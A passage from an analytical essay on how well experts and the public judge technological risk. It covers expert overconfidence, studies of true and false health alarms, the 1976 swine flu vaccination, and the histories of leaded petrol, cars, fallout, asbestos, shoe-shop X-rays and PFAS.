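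The physicist John Holdren made a more general objection in 1976, which Slovic and colleagues quote. He argued that nuclear plants are so complicated that the chance of a serious mistake in the safety analysis is much larger than the tiny probability of disaster that the analysis produces. Suppose an analysis puts the chance of a disaster at one in two million, but there is a 1 per cent chance that the analysts missed something and the real figure is one in 10,000. The overall chance of disaster is then about three times the published one. Holdren's argument gives the public a decent reason to doubt very small numbers from experts, although it doesn't supply a replacement figure.

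Engineers also do badly on problems whose answers can be checked. In 1976 Hynes and Vanmarcke reported on seven internationally known specialists who had predicted how high an embankment could rise before the clay beneath it gave way. Each engineer gave a range meant to have a 50 per cent chance of containing the true height, and all seven ranges missed it. If the ranges had been as good as the engineers thought, and their errors unrelated, the chance of this would have been 1 in 128. Their errors probably were related, since they shared much of the same training, but in that case asking several experts gives less protection against error.

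Experts can also fail to notice what a list of dangers leaves out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed car mechanics a diagram of the reasons a car might not start and asked them to estimate how often each was the cause. Mechanics who saw the full diagram put 6 per cent of failures under "other". A different group, whose diagram omitted several of the main causes, should have put about 44 per cent there but put only about 22 per cent. The mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, did only a little better than ordinary people. A safety analyst who forgets a cause of failure may similarly fail to notice the omission.

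Lay people are overconfident too. In a follow-up to the causes-of-death study, participants judged which of two causes of death was more common and gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right only 73 per cent of the time. At a million to one, they were still wrong one time in ten. The record of expert error is therefore a reason to widen the ranges around experts' estimates, but not to replace those estimates with the public's.

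### What do people mean by "risk"?

In a 1987 US Environmental Protection Agency study, experts ranked 31 environmental problems. According to Bostrom's *Risk Perceptions*, the experts put indoor radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground, at the top along with workers' exposure to chemicals. In Roper polls from around the same time, the public worried most about chemical waste disposal and water pollution, and ranked indoor air pollution much lower.

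A good deal of money depends on which ranking of risks is right. In 1990 the Environmental Protection Agency's scientific advisers recommended that it concentrate on the problems where it could reduce risk the most. The agency took this to mean that radon should come first if it is the largest risk and the easiest to reduce. Bostrom points out that, by that logic, the government should spend at least as much on radon as on Superfund, its programme for cleaning up toxic waste sites.

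Defenders of the public often reply that lay people are judging more than the number of deaths, not miscounting them. When they call something risky, they may also mean that it is unfair, that they can't control it, or that it could kill many people at once. They might then rank chemical waste above radon because a company dumped the waste and kept the profits, whereas radon occurs naturally.

There is decent evidence for this. In *Rating the Risks*, the researchers could predict the average ratings of League members and students almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.95, from four things: people's own estimates of yearly deaths, how much worse they thought a disastrous year would be, how much they dreaded the hazard, and how likely they thought a mishap was to be fatal. The experts' ratings were unrelated to dread or any of the other traits. For nuclear power, the potential for disaster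 seemed to explain most or all of the difference between rated risk and yearly deaths. It explained much less for the other hazards, few of which could cause a catastrophe. Sjöberg's objection that dread may be a result of perceived risk also applies here.

Other researchers found less difference between what lay people and experts mean by risk. Bostrom describes a 1981 study by Detlof von Winterfeldt and colleagues, who concluded that the probability of death is a primary influence on intuitive judgements of risk, and that lay people and experts may both rely on it in some circumstances. They agreed that the potential for catastrophe also affects lay judgements.

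A broader meaning of "risk" explains some of the gap between lay risk ratings and death counts, but it can't explain the errors in the causes-of-death study. Lichtenstein and colleagues asked how many people died, not whether the deaths were fair or frightening. Participants who thought accidents killed as many people as disease were wrong about the counts themselves.

Experts don't agree on a definition of risk either. Some judge a hazard by the worst that could happen, and others by the average loss, calculated by multiplying each possible loss by its probability and adding the results. Suppose one technology kills 1,000 people every year, while another has a one in a thousand chance each year of killing 500,000 people and otherwise kills nobody. The second technology causes an average of 500 deaths a year, so it is half as risky by the average and 500 times as risky by the worst year.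 Two experts could therefore accept these numbers and still disagree about which technology is riskier.

Experts also have to decide which harms to include. An analyst who counts only cancers will set different priorities from one who also counts damage to wildlife. Experts' judgements also seem to depend on their field and employer. Bostrom cites surveys in which life scientists judged nuclear power and radioactive waste riskier than other scientists did, and university scientists saw more risk in them than scientists who worked as business consultants did.

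In *Risk*, a 1989 guide to these controversies written for the National Research Council, Fischhoff suggests that people may disagree more about what risk is than about how large it is. If so, giving the public better death statistics will settle only some of the arguments. A death count could refute someone who expects a nuclear accident to kill 100,000 people, but not someone who rates nuclear power as the greatest risk because an accident would be impossible to control.

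## How often have public alarms about technology proved right?

A few researchers have collected old alarms about technology and checked each one against later evidence. In one collection more than half of the alarms proved right, and in another almost none did, largely because the researchers collected very different alarms.

Edward Lawless made the first large collection of public alarms about technology. In the 1970s his team looked for episodes since the Second World War in which news about a technology had worried part of the public, and found more than 200. In 1977 he published detailed histories of 45. He wanted the 45 to be representative but chose them without strict rules. He also left out routine dangers such as transport accidents, factory fires and mine disasters, so readers can't tell from the collection whether people worry enough about everyday hazards.

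In *True Warnings and False Alarms* (2004), the sociologist Allan Mazur judged whether the danger had been real in 31 of these cases, all health warnings from 1948 to 1971. They included warnings about fluoridated water, birth control pills, nuclear weapons tests and the artificial sweetener cyclamate. According to Resources' review of the book, he used old cases because the verdict on many of them had changed since Lawless wrote.

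Lawless judged 18 of the 31 warnings true and 13 false, so 58 per cent were right. If this small sample were a random draw from a large pool of health warnings, the 95 per cent confidence interval (a range that should contain the pool's true rate in about 95 of every 100 such draws) would run from about 41 to 74 per cent. The count is therefore compatible with anything from most warnings being false to nearly three quarters being true. Lawless didn't pick his cases at random, so the real uncertainty is larger.

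The verdicts are also open to argument. Opponents of a technology tend to rate its risks higher than supporters do, and a critic could say that anyone who sorts alarms into true and false is simply taking a side. Thirty more years of research mostly removes that problem for a drug like thalidomide, since nobody now disputes that it damaged unborn children. It helps less with a suspected cause of cancer, where the evidence may still be limited.

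### What the true warnings had in common

Mazur also looked for clues that a newspaper reader could have noticed at the time. The clearest was the source of the warning. Warnings from scientists doing ordinary research at a recognized institution were true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizen advocates. Warnings were also more likely to be true if they appeared on their own than if the news was already full of other health scares. The amount of coverage made no difference. According to Resources, hyped warnings were as likely to be true as those that got routine treatment.

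These clues rest on few cases. Suppose scientists raised 15 of the 31 warnings, and 12 of those were true, compared with 6 of the other 16. Changing three verdicts could then cut the ratio between the two success rates from 2.1 to 1.5. A pattern found by searching 31 cases also needs testing on new ones. The clues would have been misleading about Rachel Carson's warning on DDT, which came from a writer outside any research institution, soon after scares over thalidomide and over weedkiller on cranberries.

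This is weak evidence about the lay public's own judgement, because when a laboratory raised the alarm, people who worried were relying on the laboratory. The finding about coverage is more relevant. If heavier coverage frightens more people, the size of a scare was probably no guide to whether the warning was true. But all 31 warnings had attracted enough attention for Lawless's team to find them, so the finding only compares warnings that got attention with those that got more. It can't show whether technologies that alarm people are more dangerous than technologies that don't.

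### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The precautionary principle holds that governments should act against a suspected danger before the evidence is conclusive. Critics often complain that it leads to rules against harmless things. Starting from that complaint, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature, interviewed experts, and compiled 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm or needless regulation. Most came from a few books, including Mazur's. For each case, they looked first for a review by an international body such as the World Health Organization, then for one by a national agency, and used journal articles if they found neither.

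Only four cases passed their strict test for a false positive, which requires both government action and high confidence that the danger wasn't real.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
| Jury still out | 32 | Weedkiller on cranberries |
| Alarm that never led to regulation | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Danger defined too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
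| One risk traded for another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

Some cases, such as nitrites, don't count as simple errors. Nitrites can form cancer-causing compounds in the body, but they also prevent botulism, so a ban would have replaced one danger with another. In 1978 American regulators instead ordered producers to use less nitrite and to add a chemical that blocks the harmful reaction. Within a year after a monitoring programme began, nearly all bacon was free of detectable amounts of the compounds.

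Hansen and Tickner upheld four of the 88 accusations of false alarm, but that share is not the error rate of cautious regulation. The 88 cases were on the list because somebody thought the alarm was mistaken, which makes it more striking that 28 of them turned out to involve real risks. However, a search of published complaints would miss any needless rule that nobody wrote about.

The list also allows a rough comparison of Hansen and Tickner's judgments with Mazur's. They credit seven of the alleged false alarms to Mazur's book and accepted none of them as false alarms. They classed mercury in fish and the flavouring monosodium glutamate as real risks. They put Chemical Mace and laundry detergents under alarms that never led to regulation, which could still be false. They put the cranberry scare of 1959, which Resources calls false, under "jury still out". So some of the disagreement is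 about facts, but much of it comes from the definitions.

Saccharin is the simplest of the four accepted cases. In 1977 the United States began requiring a cancer warning on the sweetener, after experiments found it caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists later concluded that the mechanism in rats doesn't appear to apply to people, and the government dropped the label. Hansen and Tickner still think the label was reasonable in 1977, since nobody could have known that rats would be the only species affected.

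Food irradiation uses gamma rays, X-rays or electron beams to kill insects and bacteria. American regulators allowed irradiated canned bacon in 1963 but withdrew permission in 1968, after a review found that animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving young. They approved no new uses until the 1980s, by which time the World Health Organization had reviewed the research and found the method safe for consumers. Shoppers were still reluctant to buy irradiated food, and many observers think this is the main reason the technique remains uncommon. Of the four cases, this is the clearest example of fear among the general public. Hansen and Tickner found no comparable evidence that irradiation was safe for workers, so the conclusion that it is safe applies only to people who eat the food.

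Southern corn leaf blight badly damaged corn in the United States in 1970. The Department of Agriculture expected a repeat in 1971 and decided on extra planting. The blight returned but was much less destructive, probably because of the weather.

### The swine flu vaccination of 1976

In late January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, fell ill with a respiratory infection, and one died after a forced march. The cause was a new flu virus that resembled the one that killed 40 to 50 million people in the pandemic of 1918 and 1919. *Swine Influenza A Outbreak, Fort Dix, New Jersey, 1976* (Gaydos, Top and colleagues, 2006) puts the population of the base at 19,000. Blood tests showed that about 200 recruits had caught the virus, according to *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics*, and most cases were mild.

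Officials had several reasons to expect worse. As far as they knew, every new strain of flu had caused a major epidemic. New strains also tended to appear at low levels late in one flu season and spread widely in the next. Epidemics had come eleven years apart, in 1946, 1957 and 1968, and officials thought the next might come in 1977, although that pattern pointed to 1979. Another theory was that the deadliest strains came back every 60 or 70 years.

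In March, a committee that advised the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal public health agency, favoured vaccinating the whole population as soon as possible. One member suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic, but the committee never discussed this properly. Some experts say that David Sencer, the agency's director, and a few others talked it over during a break and decided that distributing the stored vaccine would take too long. In 1957, doctors had given only about a quarter of the available doses before the large outbreaks began.

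President Gerald Ford met the country's leading flu experts on 24 March, and they voted unanimously to go ahead. Many of the scientists later said he seemed to have made up his mind already. He asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate everyone. There was some evidence by then that the virus was mild. British researchers had given it to six volunteers. Only four developed symptoms, all minor, and the researchers had concluded that a pandemic was very unlikely.

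The public was probably less worried than the government. In a Gallup poll reported on 31 August, 93 per cent of Americans had heard of the programme, but only 53 per cent planned to get the injection.

Vaccination started on 1 October and reached more than 40 million people. CDC stopped it in December because of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease that can paralyse and sometimes kill. By mid-December the agency had reports of 107 cases, including six deaths. The rate was about one in 100,000 to 200,000 among vaccinated people and less than one in a million among everyone else. Officials who ran the programme recall in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* that epidemiologists argued over whether doctors were just looking harder for the disease, but most thought the difference was real. A later review, *Vaccine Hesitancy*, puts the excess at one case per 100,000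 people vaccinated, which would be about 450 cases in all.

Swine flu did not spread beyond Fort Dix. Federal, state and local agencies had spent about $125 million on the vaccination campaign, and more than 4,100 lawsuits cost the government roughly another $100 million. The New York Times called the affair a "fiasco", as quoted in Discover's *The Public Health Legacy of the 1976 Swine Flu Outbreak*.

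The virologist Edwin Kilbourne had warned of a possible pandemic in the same newspaper that February. Thirty years later, in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*, he still defended immediate vaccination, arguing that it followed from the science available in an unprecedented situation. The costs partly support him. The 1968 epidemic killed about 33,000 Americans and cost the economy an estimated $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented half of that loss, spending $225 million on it would have been worthwhile if the chance of a similar epidemic was above about 12 per cent. The alarm was false, but the decision to act on it wasn't obviously wrong, and Hansen and Tickner say much the same. A better criticism is that officials hardly considered stockpiling the vaccine, which would have spared people the side effects once it was clear that no epidemic was coming.

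The case is odd evidence about public fear of technology because people in government raised the alarm, and they feared a virus. The technology involved was the vaccine, which also did some harm. The corn blight alarm was not about technology either, so only saccharin and food irradiation remain as examples of such fear.

### Did a belief in precaution shape the result?

The European Environment Agency published Hansen and Tickner's review in a series about warnings that governments had ignored for too long. Every case in the first volume was such a warning. Its editors invited industry to suggest examples of needless caution but received none they considered suitable. A reader might reasonably suspect that the agency wanted the review to find few false alarms.

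The agency can't have dictated the count, because Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner had already identified the same four cases in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007). They had also concluded that worries about false positives were no reasonable argument against the precautionary principle. Any bias was probably in the method.

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomes the attempt to count false positives but says that the criteria label many uncertain risks as real when nobody has demonstrated any harm. Examples include treating regulators' deliberately pessimistic assumptions as true values, and treating the assumption that children swallow contaminated soil as evidence that the feared dioxin risk is real. Under such criteria, even a danger that doesn't exist could count as real, which might explain why so few false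 positives turned up.

The standards of proof were uneven. Classifying an alarm as a false positive required high confidence that there was no harm, while classifying it as a real risk required only a hazard and some exposure to it, with no minimum amount of damage. The treatment of nuclear power is also questionable. Hansen and Tickner reject the claim that fear led the United States to restrict it too much, partly because nuclear electricity was expensive. Cost may well explain why utilities stopped ordering reactors, but it doesn't show whether the public was right about radiation.

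Leaked documents show that some companies recruited scientists and media experts to deny that their products were dangerous. This may have added real hazards to the list of alleged scares, which included second-hand smoke, damage to the ozone layer and global warming. These could be classed as false alarms only on a very hostile reading of the criteria.

Hansen and Tickner have a good case that critics of regulation often call something a false alarm when it isn't. Their broader conclusion, that false positives are "few and far between" compared with dangers that governments missed, doesn't follow from their count, because they had no comparable sample of missed dangers. They also admit that other researchers might sort the 88 cases somewhat differently.

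### Cancer clusters

Cancer clusters are a better test of alarms that ordinary people raise. A cluster is more cancer cases than expected in a group of people in one area over a particular period. Reports of suspected clusters come most often from residents, doctors and community groups, according to the CDC's *Cancer Characteristics, Definitions, and Recent Investigations*.

Goodman, Naiman and colleagues (2012), in *Cancer clusters in the USA*, gathered every public report they could find of a state or federal investigation into a suspected cancer cluster between January 1990 and September 2011. The 428 investigations they found covered 567 cancers or groups of cancers. Investigators confirmed an excess for 72 of these, or 13 per cent. They linked three of the 72 to a suspected exposure and found a clear cause for only one.

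That one was in the Charleston area of South Carolina, where cancer of the lining of the lung was about four times as common as expected from the statewide rate. Twelve of the 19 patients had worked at the naval shipyard, and doctors already knew that asbestos caused this cancer in shipyard workers.

The other two links are much weaker. In Woburn, Massachusetts, where two wells were contaminated, children's risk of leukaemia rose with the amount of well water their mothers had received during pregnancy. The estimated odds were about eight times higher in exposed children, but the study was so small that the plausible range was from slightly lower to 95 times higher. In Toms River, New Jersey, researchers linked environmental exposures before birth to leukaemia in girls but not in boys.

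The CDC investigated 108 reported cancer clusters between 1961 and 1982 and found no clear cause for any of them. A separate investigation of Kaposi's sarcoma, a rare cancer, did find a clear cause in the early 1980s.

Chance produces many cancer clusters. Imagine 10,000 towns where everybody has the same risk of cancer. About 250 of them will by luck have a number of cases so high that a statistician would expect it only 2.5 per cent of the time. If people in those towns are the ones who call the health department, investigators will confirm the excess but never find a cause, and residents who suspect the local factory will be wrong.

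One in 428 is not the rate at which people who blame a technology for cancer are right, because in many of the investigations nobody had named a suspected cause. Illinois supplied 139 of the 428, and 137 of its reports listed no suspected exposure. Goodman and colleagues also excluded workplace clusters and investigations prompted by a known chemical spill or industrial site, where a real cause is most likely.

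Failing to find a cause for cancers in a community doesn't prove there was none. By the time a cancer appears, people may have moved away, and nobody can measure what they breathed or drank. The CDC notes that several studies published between 2010 and 2020 found significant associations between cancer in a community and an environmental exposure, although most could only estimate exposure indirectly, for example from how close people lived to a site.

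The 428 investigations may also overstate how often public alarms prove right, because the weakest alarms never reach a formal investigation. American health agencies receive perhaps 1,000 to 2,000 inquiries a year about suspected disease clusters and settle most of them in the first phone call.

### Why do the rates differ so much?

How people arrived at their suspicions probably explains much of the gap between 58 per cent and almost none. Laboratory scientists usually begin with a substance and a measured effect, whereas residents begin with sick neighbours and look for a cause that may not exist. Mazur's finding that warnings from research institutions proved right more often fits this explanation, though his sample contains national news stories, which reporters and editors had already scrutinised to some extent.

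The answer also depends on the threshold for harm. Goodman and colleagues count the Woburn wells as an uncertain link because the investigators could not show that the water caused the leukaemia. By Hansen and Tickner's standard, contaminated water that people drank could count as a real risk even if nobody could trace a case of cancer to it. Neither standard is unreasonable, but a researcher could turn Woburn from a failed alarm into a successful one just by switching standards.

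Unsettled cases make an even larger difference. Only 5 per cent of the 88 alleged false alarms met the strict definition. The share rises to 17 per cent if the 11 that never led to regulation were all groundless too, and to 53 per cent if the 32 open cases also prove harmless. Mazur's 42 per cent falls within that range, but he classified every warning as true or false, so his figure depends on verdicts that a more cautious judge might not have given.

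Mazur's rate of roughly one in two is the most relevant of these figures for a new health warning that has already made national news, though it has a wide margin of error. It would be far too high for a neighbourhood's suspicion about a run of cancers. All three collections include only technologies that caused alarm, so they can't supply a likelihood ratio or show how often serious harm occurred without public alarm.

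## Which harmful technologies did people fear in time, and which did they miss?

To find out how often the public misses a real danger, one has to start with technologies known to have done harm and check whether people worried as those technologies spread. Leaded petrol, motor cars and fallout from nuclear tests caused early alarm. Asbestos, X-ray machines in shoe shops and the industrial chemicals called PFAS spread for decades with very little public alarm.

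### Leaded petrol

In 1922 engineers at General Motors found that adding tetraethyl lead, a liquid lead compound, to petrol stopped engines from knocking, which made more powerful cars possible. The fuel went on sale in February 1923, although doctors already knew that lead was poisonous. *A 'Gift of God'?*, by Rosner and Markowitz, reports that the chemist William Mansfield Clark had warned the US Public Health Service in October 1922 that lead dust would probably hang low over busy streets. The Surgeon General asked the manufacturers whether they had considered this. Thomas Midgley, who had led the discovery, replied that they had thought about it seriously but had no experimental data.

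General Motors then paid the federal Bureau of Mines to test exhaust fumes, on condition that the bureau gave the press no progress reports. Bureau staff avoided the word "lead" even in their own letters, in case the letters leaked. By late 1924 the Ethyl Corporation, which marketed the additive, had the right to approve the bureau's papers before publication.

The secrecy around leaded petrol ended in the last week of October 1924, when five of the 49 men at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died and 35 others fell ill, many with tremors and hallucinations. Newspapers called the substance "looney gas". Reporters also uncovered more than 300 poisonings at a DuPont plant, which workers had nicknamed "the House of the Butterflies" because so many of them hallucinated insects. New York City, Philadelphia and many other places banned leaded petrol.

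The Bureau of Mines published reassuring preliminary findings the day after the fifth man died, but they convinced few critics. In May 1925 the Ethyl Corporation suspended sales, and the Surgeon General held a conference in Washington. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, predicted there that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everybody would be using leaded gasoline before the public and the government noticed.

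The conference asked for a committee of independent experts, who had about seven months to study 252 men in two Ohio cities. *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (Howell, Chesney and colleagues, 1926) reported "no good grounds" for a ban if states regulated the fuel properly. It also warned that longer use might cause chronic disease that such a short study could not detect, and urged the government to keep investigating. The government did not, and scientists working for the Ethyl Corporation did the later research.

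Public worry then faded. When Chicago banned leaded petrol in 1984, the New York Times called the ban the first of its kind, although it had itself reported on the bans of the 1920s. Specialists had lost interest too. According to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation*, many public health experts in the early 1970s thought that old paint was the main danger to children and that a campaign against petrol would distract from the paint problem.

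In *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* (2022), McFarland, Hauer and Reuben estimate that lead had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of about 824 million points, an average of 2.6 points per person. People born between 1966 and 1970 lost the most, at an average of 5.9 points. Children's blood lead was not measured nationally before 1976, so McFarland and colleagues inferred earlier levels from petrol consumption. Their total includes losses from lead in paint and pipes, but petrol was the main source of lead from the 1940s until the late 1980s.

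The number of deaths from lead is much less certain. *Car harm* (Miner, Smith and colleagues, 2024) attributes between 0.9 and 5.7 million deaths so far to lead from vehicles, counting batteries and paint as well as fuel. *Global burden of cardiovascular disease attributable to lead exposure* (2026) puts deaths from heart and circulatory disease due to lead from all sources at about 1.5 million in 2021, but the uncertainty range runs from below zero to 3.1 million, so the data are compatible with no such deaths. *The impact of environmental pollution and climate change on hypertension* (2026) argues that one estimate of 412,000 American deaths a year is inflated because it did not account for the steep fall in blood lead after the first measurements. Lead's effect on children's intelligence is better established.

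People who feared leaded petrol in 1924 were right that it was dangerous, although motorists did not go mad the way refinery workers had. But the alarm lasted only a few years, and most of the damage came decades later.

### Motor cars

The National Conference on Street and Highway Safety (1924) counted 22,600 deaths on American streets and roads in 1923, and the toll from accidents had risen 80 per cent in seven years. Cars were involved in about 85 per cent of the accidents. Herbert Hoover, the commerce secretary who had called the conference, said a very large share of the dead and injured had been on foot.

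By then many city people were furious. Streetsblog's *How Cars Won the Early Battle for the Streets* (2011) quotes passages from a book by the historian Peter Norton that describe mobs attacking reckless drivers. Norton's *When Cities Treated Cars as Dangerous Intruders* quotes letters to a St Louis newspaper, one of which suggested an "antiautomobile league". Judges and juries tended to side with pedestrians, who had always been free to walk in the road. In November 1924 the New York Times called the car far more destructive than the machine gun, in an article partly reprinted on the blog Breakfast on Bikes (2024).

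The press was slow to cover car accidents. Hoover said that newspapers had rarely put them on the front page two or three years earlier. By the time of his conference, the country had 12 million cars. People were also reacting to deaths that had already happened, which is easier than predicting them.

The anger may not have been as widespread as the letters suggest. In 1922, Cincinnati voters considered an ordinance that would have required every car in the city to have a device limiting it to 25 miles per hour. According to Cincinnati Magazine's *How Automobiles Chased Cincinnati's Pedestrians Onto the Sidewalks*, 14,012 people voted for it and 92,427 against, in a year when cars killed 103 people there. Opponents had raised about five times as much money as supporters. They also reasonably objected that a driver could defeat the device by coasting downhill in neutral, so some people who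 feared cars may have voted no.

Norton attributes the change in attitudes to a deliberate campaign by motor clubs, manufacturers and their allies, who promoted the idea that streets were for vehicles and that pedestrians were responsible for keeping out of the way. By 1930, according to a University of Virginia (2006) article on his work, people routinely used the insult "jaywalker" for pedestrians doing things that had once been acceptable.

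The spread of cars probably helped the campaign. Hoover estimated that 75 per cent of Americans already used them in some way, and people who drive to work have less reason to want drivers off the streets. Driving was also no longer getting much more dangerous per mile. Time (1937) reported 17,200 deaths in the first half of that year, 13 per cent more than a year earlier, but people were driving about 10 per cent farther.

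The fear of cars was borne out, even though most people came to think the benefits were worth the harm. Miner and colleagues estimate that motor vehicle crashes killed between 54 and 69 million people worldwide up to 2022. WHO's *Road deaths fall by 21% globally but stronger action is needed* (2026) puts the yearly toll at 1.16 million for 2025, while the Global Burden of Disease study, as reported in The Star's *Road crashes claim 1.34 million lives yearly* (2026), puts it at 1.34 million for 2023.

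### Fallout from nuclear tests

Splitting an atom leaves two radioactive fragments on average, as Simon, Bouville and Land explain in *Fallout from Nuclear Weapons Tests and Cancer Risks*. A bomb exploded in the open air scatters these fragments over a wide area, and some end up in grass, cows and milk. American officials learned early that fallout could travel far, because the first atomic test in 1945 left fallout 200 miles away. According to IEER, a research group critical of nuclear weapons, the Atomic Energy Commission knew that contaminated milk was dangerous for most of the years it tested bombs in Nevada.

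The public learned about fallout mainly from an accident. On 1 March 1954, an American hydrogen bomb tested in the Marshall Islands was far more powerful than its designers expected. Fallout landed on inhabited islands and on the Lucky Dragon, a Japanese fishing boat. All 23 crew members fell ill, and the radio operator died that September. The story dominated the Japanese press, and millions of people in Japan signed petitions against nuclear weapons. Within weeks of the test, India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to nuclear testing.

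Protest spread in Britain and the United States over the next few years, and much of it concerned children. Crow's *Effects of Radiation and Fallout* addressed readers who wondered whether a grandchild would die of leukaemia or bone cancer at 20. In November 1961 tens of thousands of American women demonstrated under the name Women Strike for Peace. In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests except those underground. France and China did not sign. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

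IEER combined government figures with its own calculations and estimated that fallout would cause about 80,000 cancers in the United States, about 17,000 of them fatal. Thyroid cancer, which is usually treatable, accounts for 50,000 of the 80,000. Nobody can identify the individual victims. Such estimates come from multiplying a small added risk by a very large population, and they are too high if small doses do less harm than the calculation assumes.

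The risk to any one grandchild was far smaller than people feared. About two in five Americans get cancer in their lifetime, which would be around 64 million of the 160 million people alive in the early 1950s. IEER estimates that fallout added roughly one case for every 800 that would have occurred anyway. The share was higher close to the tests, where projections for about 25,000 Marshall Islanders give 170 extra cancers on top of some 10,600.

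For the country as a whole, though, protesters were right to expect thousands of deaths. They also helped reduce the number, because the treaty moved American, Soviet and British tests underground, where they released far less fallout. Some of the harm they feared therefore happened, and some was prevented. The prevented harm is hard to estimate because nobody knows how long those countries would otherwise have kept testing in the atmosphere.

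### Asbestos

Asbestos is a fibrous, fire-resistant mineral that builders and manufacturers put in insulation, roofing, ships and brake linings. Workers and factory inspectors noticed the danger first. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that the dust had sharp, glass-like particles and was injuring the people who breathed it. In 1906 a London doctor, Montague Murray, told a government committee about a patient who said he was the last survivor of ten people from his workroom.

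A British government study published in 1930 examined 363 asbestos workers and found scarred lungs in about a quarter of them. New rules on factory dust followed in 1931, but they did not cover most people who installed asbestos or worked near it. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll showed that long-serving workers in an asbestos factory had about ten times the expected rate of lung cancer. In 1960 doctors in South Africa linked asbestos to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lung. Some of their patients had only lived near the mines.

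The American press had given asbestos warnings some coverage by 1971 at the latest, since Resources for the Future's *Does the Media Raise False Alarms About Technological Risks?* (2004) includes asbestos among the warnings that Mazur studied. But American consumption did not peak until 1973. Asbestos diseases usually take decades to appear, so people are still dying from asbestos they inhaled then. The World Health Organization attributes more than 200,000 deaths a year to workplace exposure.

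### X-rays in shoe shops

From the 1920s, many shoe shops had a wooden cabinet in which customers could see the bones of their feet inside a new pair of shoes. By the early 1950s there were about 10,000 of these machines in the United States. Children liked them and sometimes used them over and over.

The danger of X-rays was already known. Clarence Dally, an assistant to Thomas Edison, had died in 1904 after years of work with them. In 1949 two articles in the *New England Journal of Medicine* warned about shoe-fitting X-ray machines, and in 1957 Pennsylvania became the first American state to ban them. Doctors and health officials, rather than ordinary customers, did most of the campaigning against the machines.

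Doctors described only a handful of injuries from shoe-fitting X-ray machines, mostly in people who used them for work, including a shoe model who lost a leg. Shops kept no record of customers' doses, so any cancers among the children would be almost impossible to trace. The public overlooked a needless danger, but the evidence of serious harm is far weaker than for asbestos.

### PFAS

PFAS are a large family of synthetic chemicals that repel water and grease and break down extremely slowly. Companies have used them in non-stick pans, waterproof clothing and firefighting foam since the mid-twentieth century. In 1951 DuPont began using one of them, PFOA, to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia.

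The manufacturers learned of the danger before doctors or the public did. By 1961, DuPont's toxicologists had found that PFOA enlarged rats' livers. In the 1970s, 3M, which supplied the chemical, found it in its workers' blood. In 1981, after a 3M study reported eye defects in newborn rats, DuPont moved women out of the area where they handled PFOA. In 1984, DuPont detected the chemical in tap water near the plant but did not tell the people drinking it.

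The public learned about the dangers of PFOA, a type of PFAS, through a farmer's lawsuit. Wilbur Tennant, whose cattle were dying beside a stream that ran from a DuPont landfill, sued the company in 1999. His lawyer, Robert Bilott, obtained DuPont's internal documents and passed the findings to regulators in 2001. A settlement with local residents paid for a health study of about 69,000 people, and by 2012 a panel of scientists had found "probable links" between PFOA and six conditions, including kidney and testicular cancer. By then nearly every American had some PFAS in their blood. National alarm came later, roughly half a century after DuPont's rat experiments.

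There is no reliable count of deaths from PFAS. The International Agency for Research on Cancer classified PFOA as a cause of human cancer in 2023, but researchers have studied other PFAS much less.

### Were these hazards too ordinary to frighten anyone?

The psychometric model offers one explanation for why people missed these harms. Asbestos, shoe-shop X-rays and PFAS all came with benefits, and any damage they did was slow and affected people one at a time, so they should score low on dread risk.

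People feared some sources of radiation much more than others. In the 1950s, parents were protesting about nuclear fallout in milk while some shoe shops were still X-raying children's feet. Both exposures could cause cancer decades later, so the delay doesn't explain why fallout caused so much more fear. People may have feared it more because it came from weapons that could destroy cities and families couldn't avoid it, whereas parents could refuse an X-ray at their local shoe shop.

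The model fits leaded petrol less well, since it was also useful and slow to harm the public but frightened people in 1924. The six cases suggest that public fear may depend more on how a harm first appears than on how it does most of its damage.

| | Early warning | When the public became alarmed | What people could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | Chemist, 1922 | 1924 | Workers dying within days |
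| Motor cars | Plain to anyone | Early 1920s | Dead and injured pedestrians |
| Fallout | Officials, 1945 | 1954 | Sick fishermen |
| Asbestos | Factory inspector, 1898 | 1960s and 1970s | Almost nothing for decades |
| Shoe-shop X-rays | Doctors, before 1920 | Never on a large scale | Almost nothing |
| PFAS | Company scientists, by 1961 | 2000s and 2010s | Dying cattle, near one plant |

In each of the three cases of early fear, somebody was hurt suddenly and the cause was obvious. This fits Slovic's finding that people treat some accidents as signs of worse to come. But a pattern in six cases is easy to find after the fact. No surveys from the 1930s show how much people dreaded asbestos, and it would be circular to infer that they felt little dread because they didn't worry.

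### Did companies hide the evidence?

Concealment is a good explanation for why people did not fear PFAS in time. Neighbours of the West Virginia plant had never heard of the chemical in their water, and the company that knew it was there did not tell them.

Company secrecy partly explains why the public worried so little about asbestos. In 1935 Sumner Simpson, the president of the manufacturer Raybestos-Manhattan, wrote to a lawyer at another asbestos company, "the less said about asbestos, the better off we are." The two companies helped pay for research on asbestos dust and controlled what the scientists could publish. Simpson's letters did not become public until lawsuits in the 1970s. But the British government had published its own findings in 1930, so anyone could have learned that asbestos dust damaged the lungs. Most people never had a reason to look, so the companies' secrecy can't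 entirely explain the lack of public worry about lung scarring.

Concealment explains very little about the shoe machines, since doctors had openly described the dangers of X-rays before the first shop bought one.

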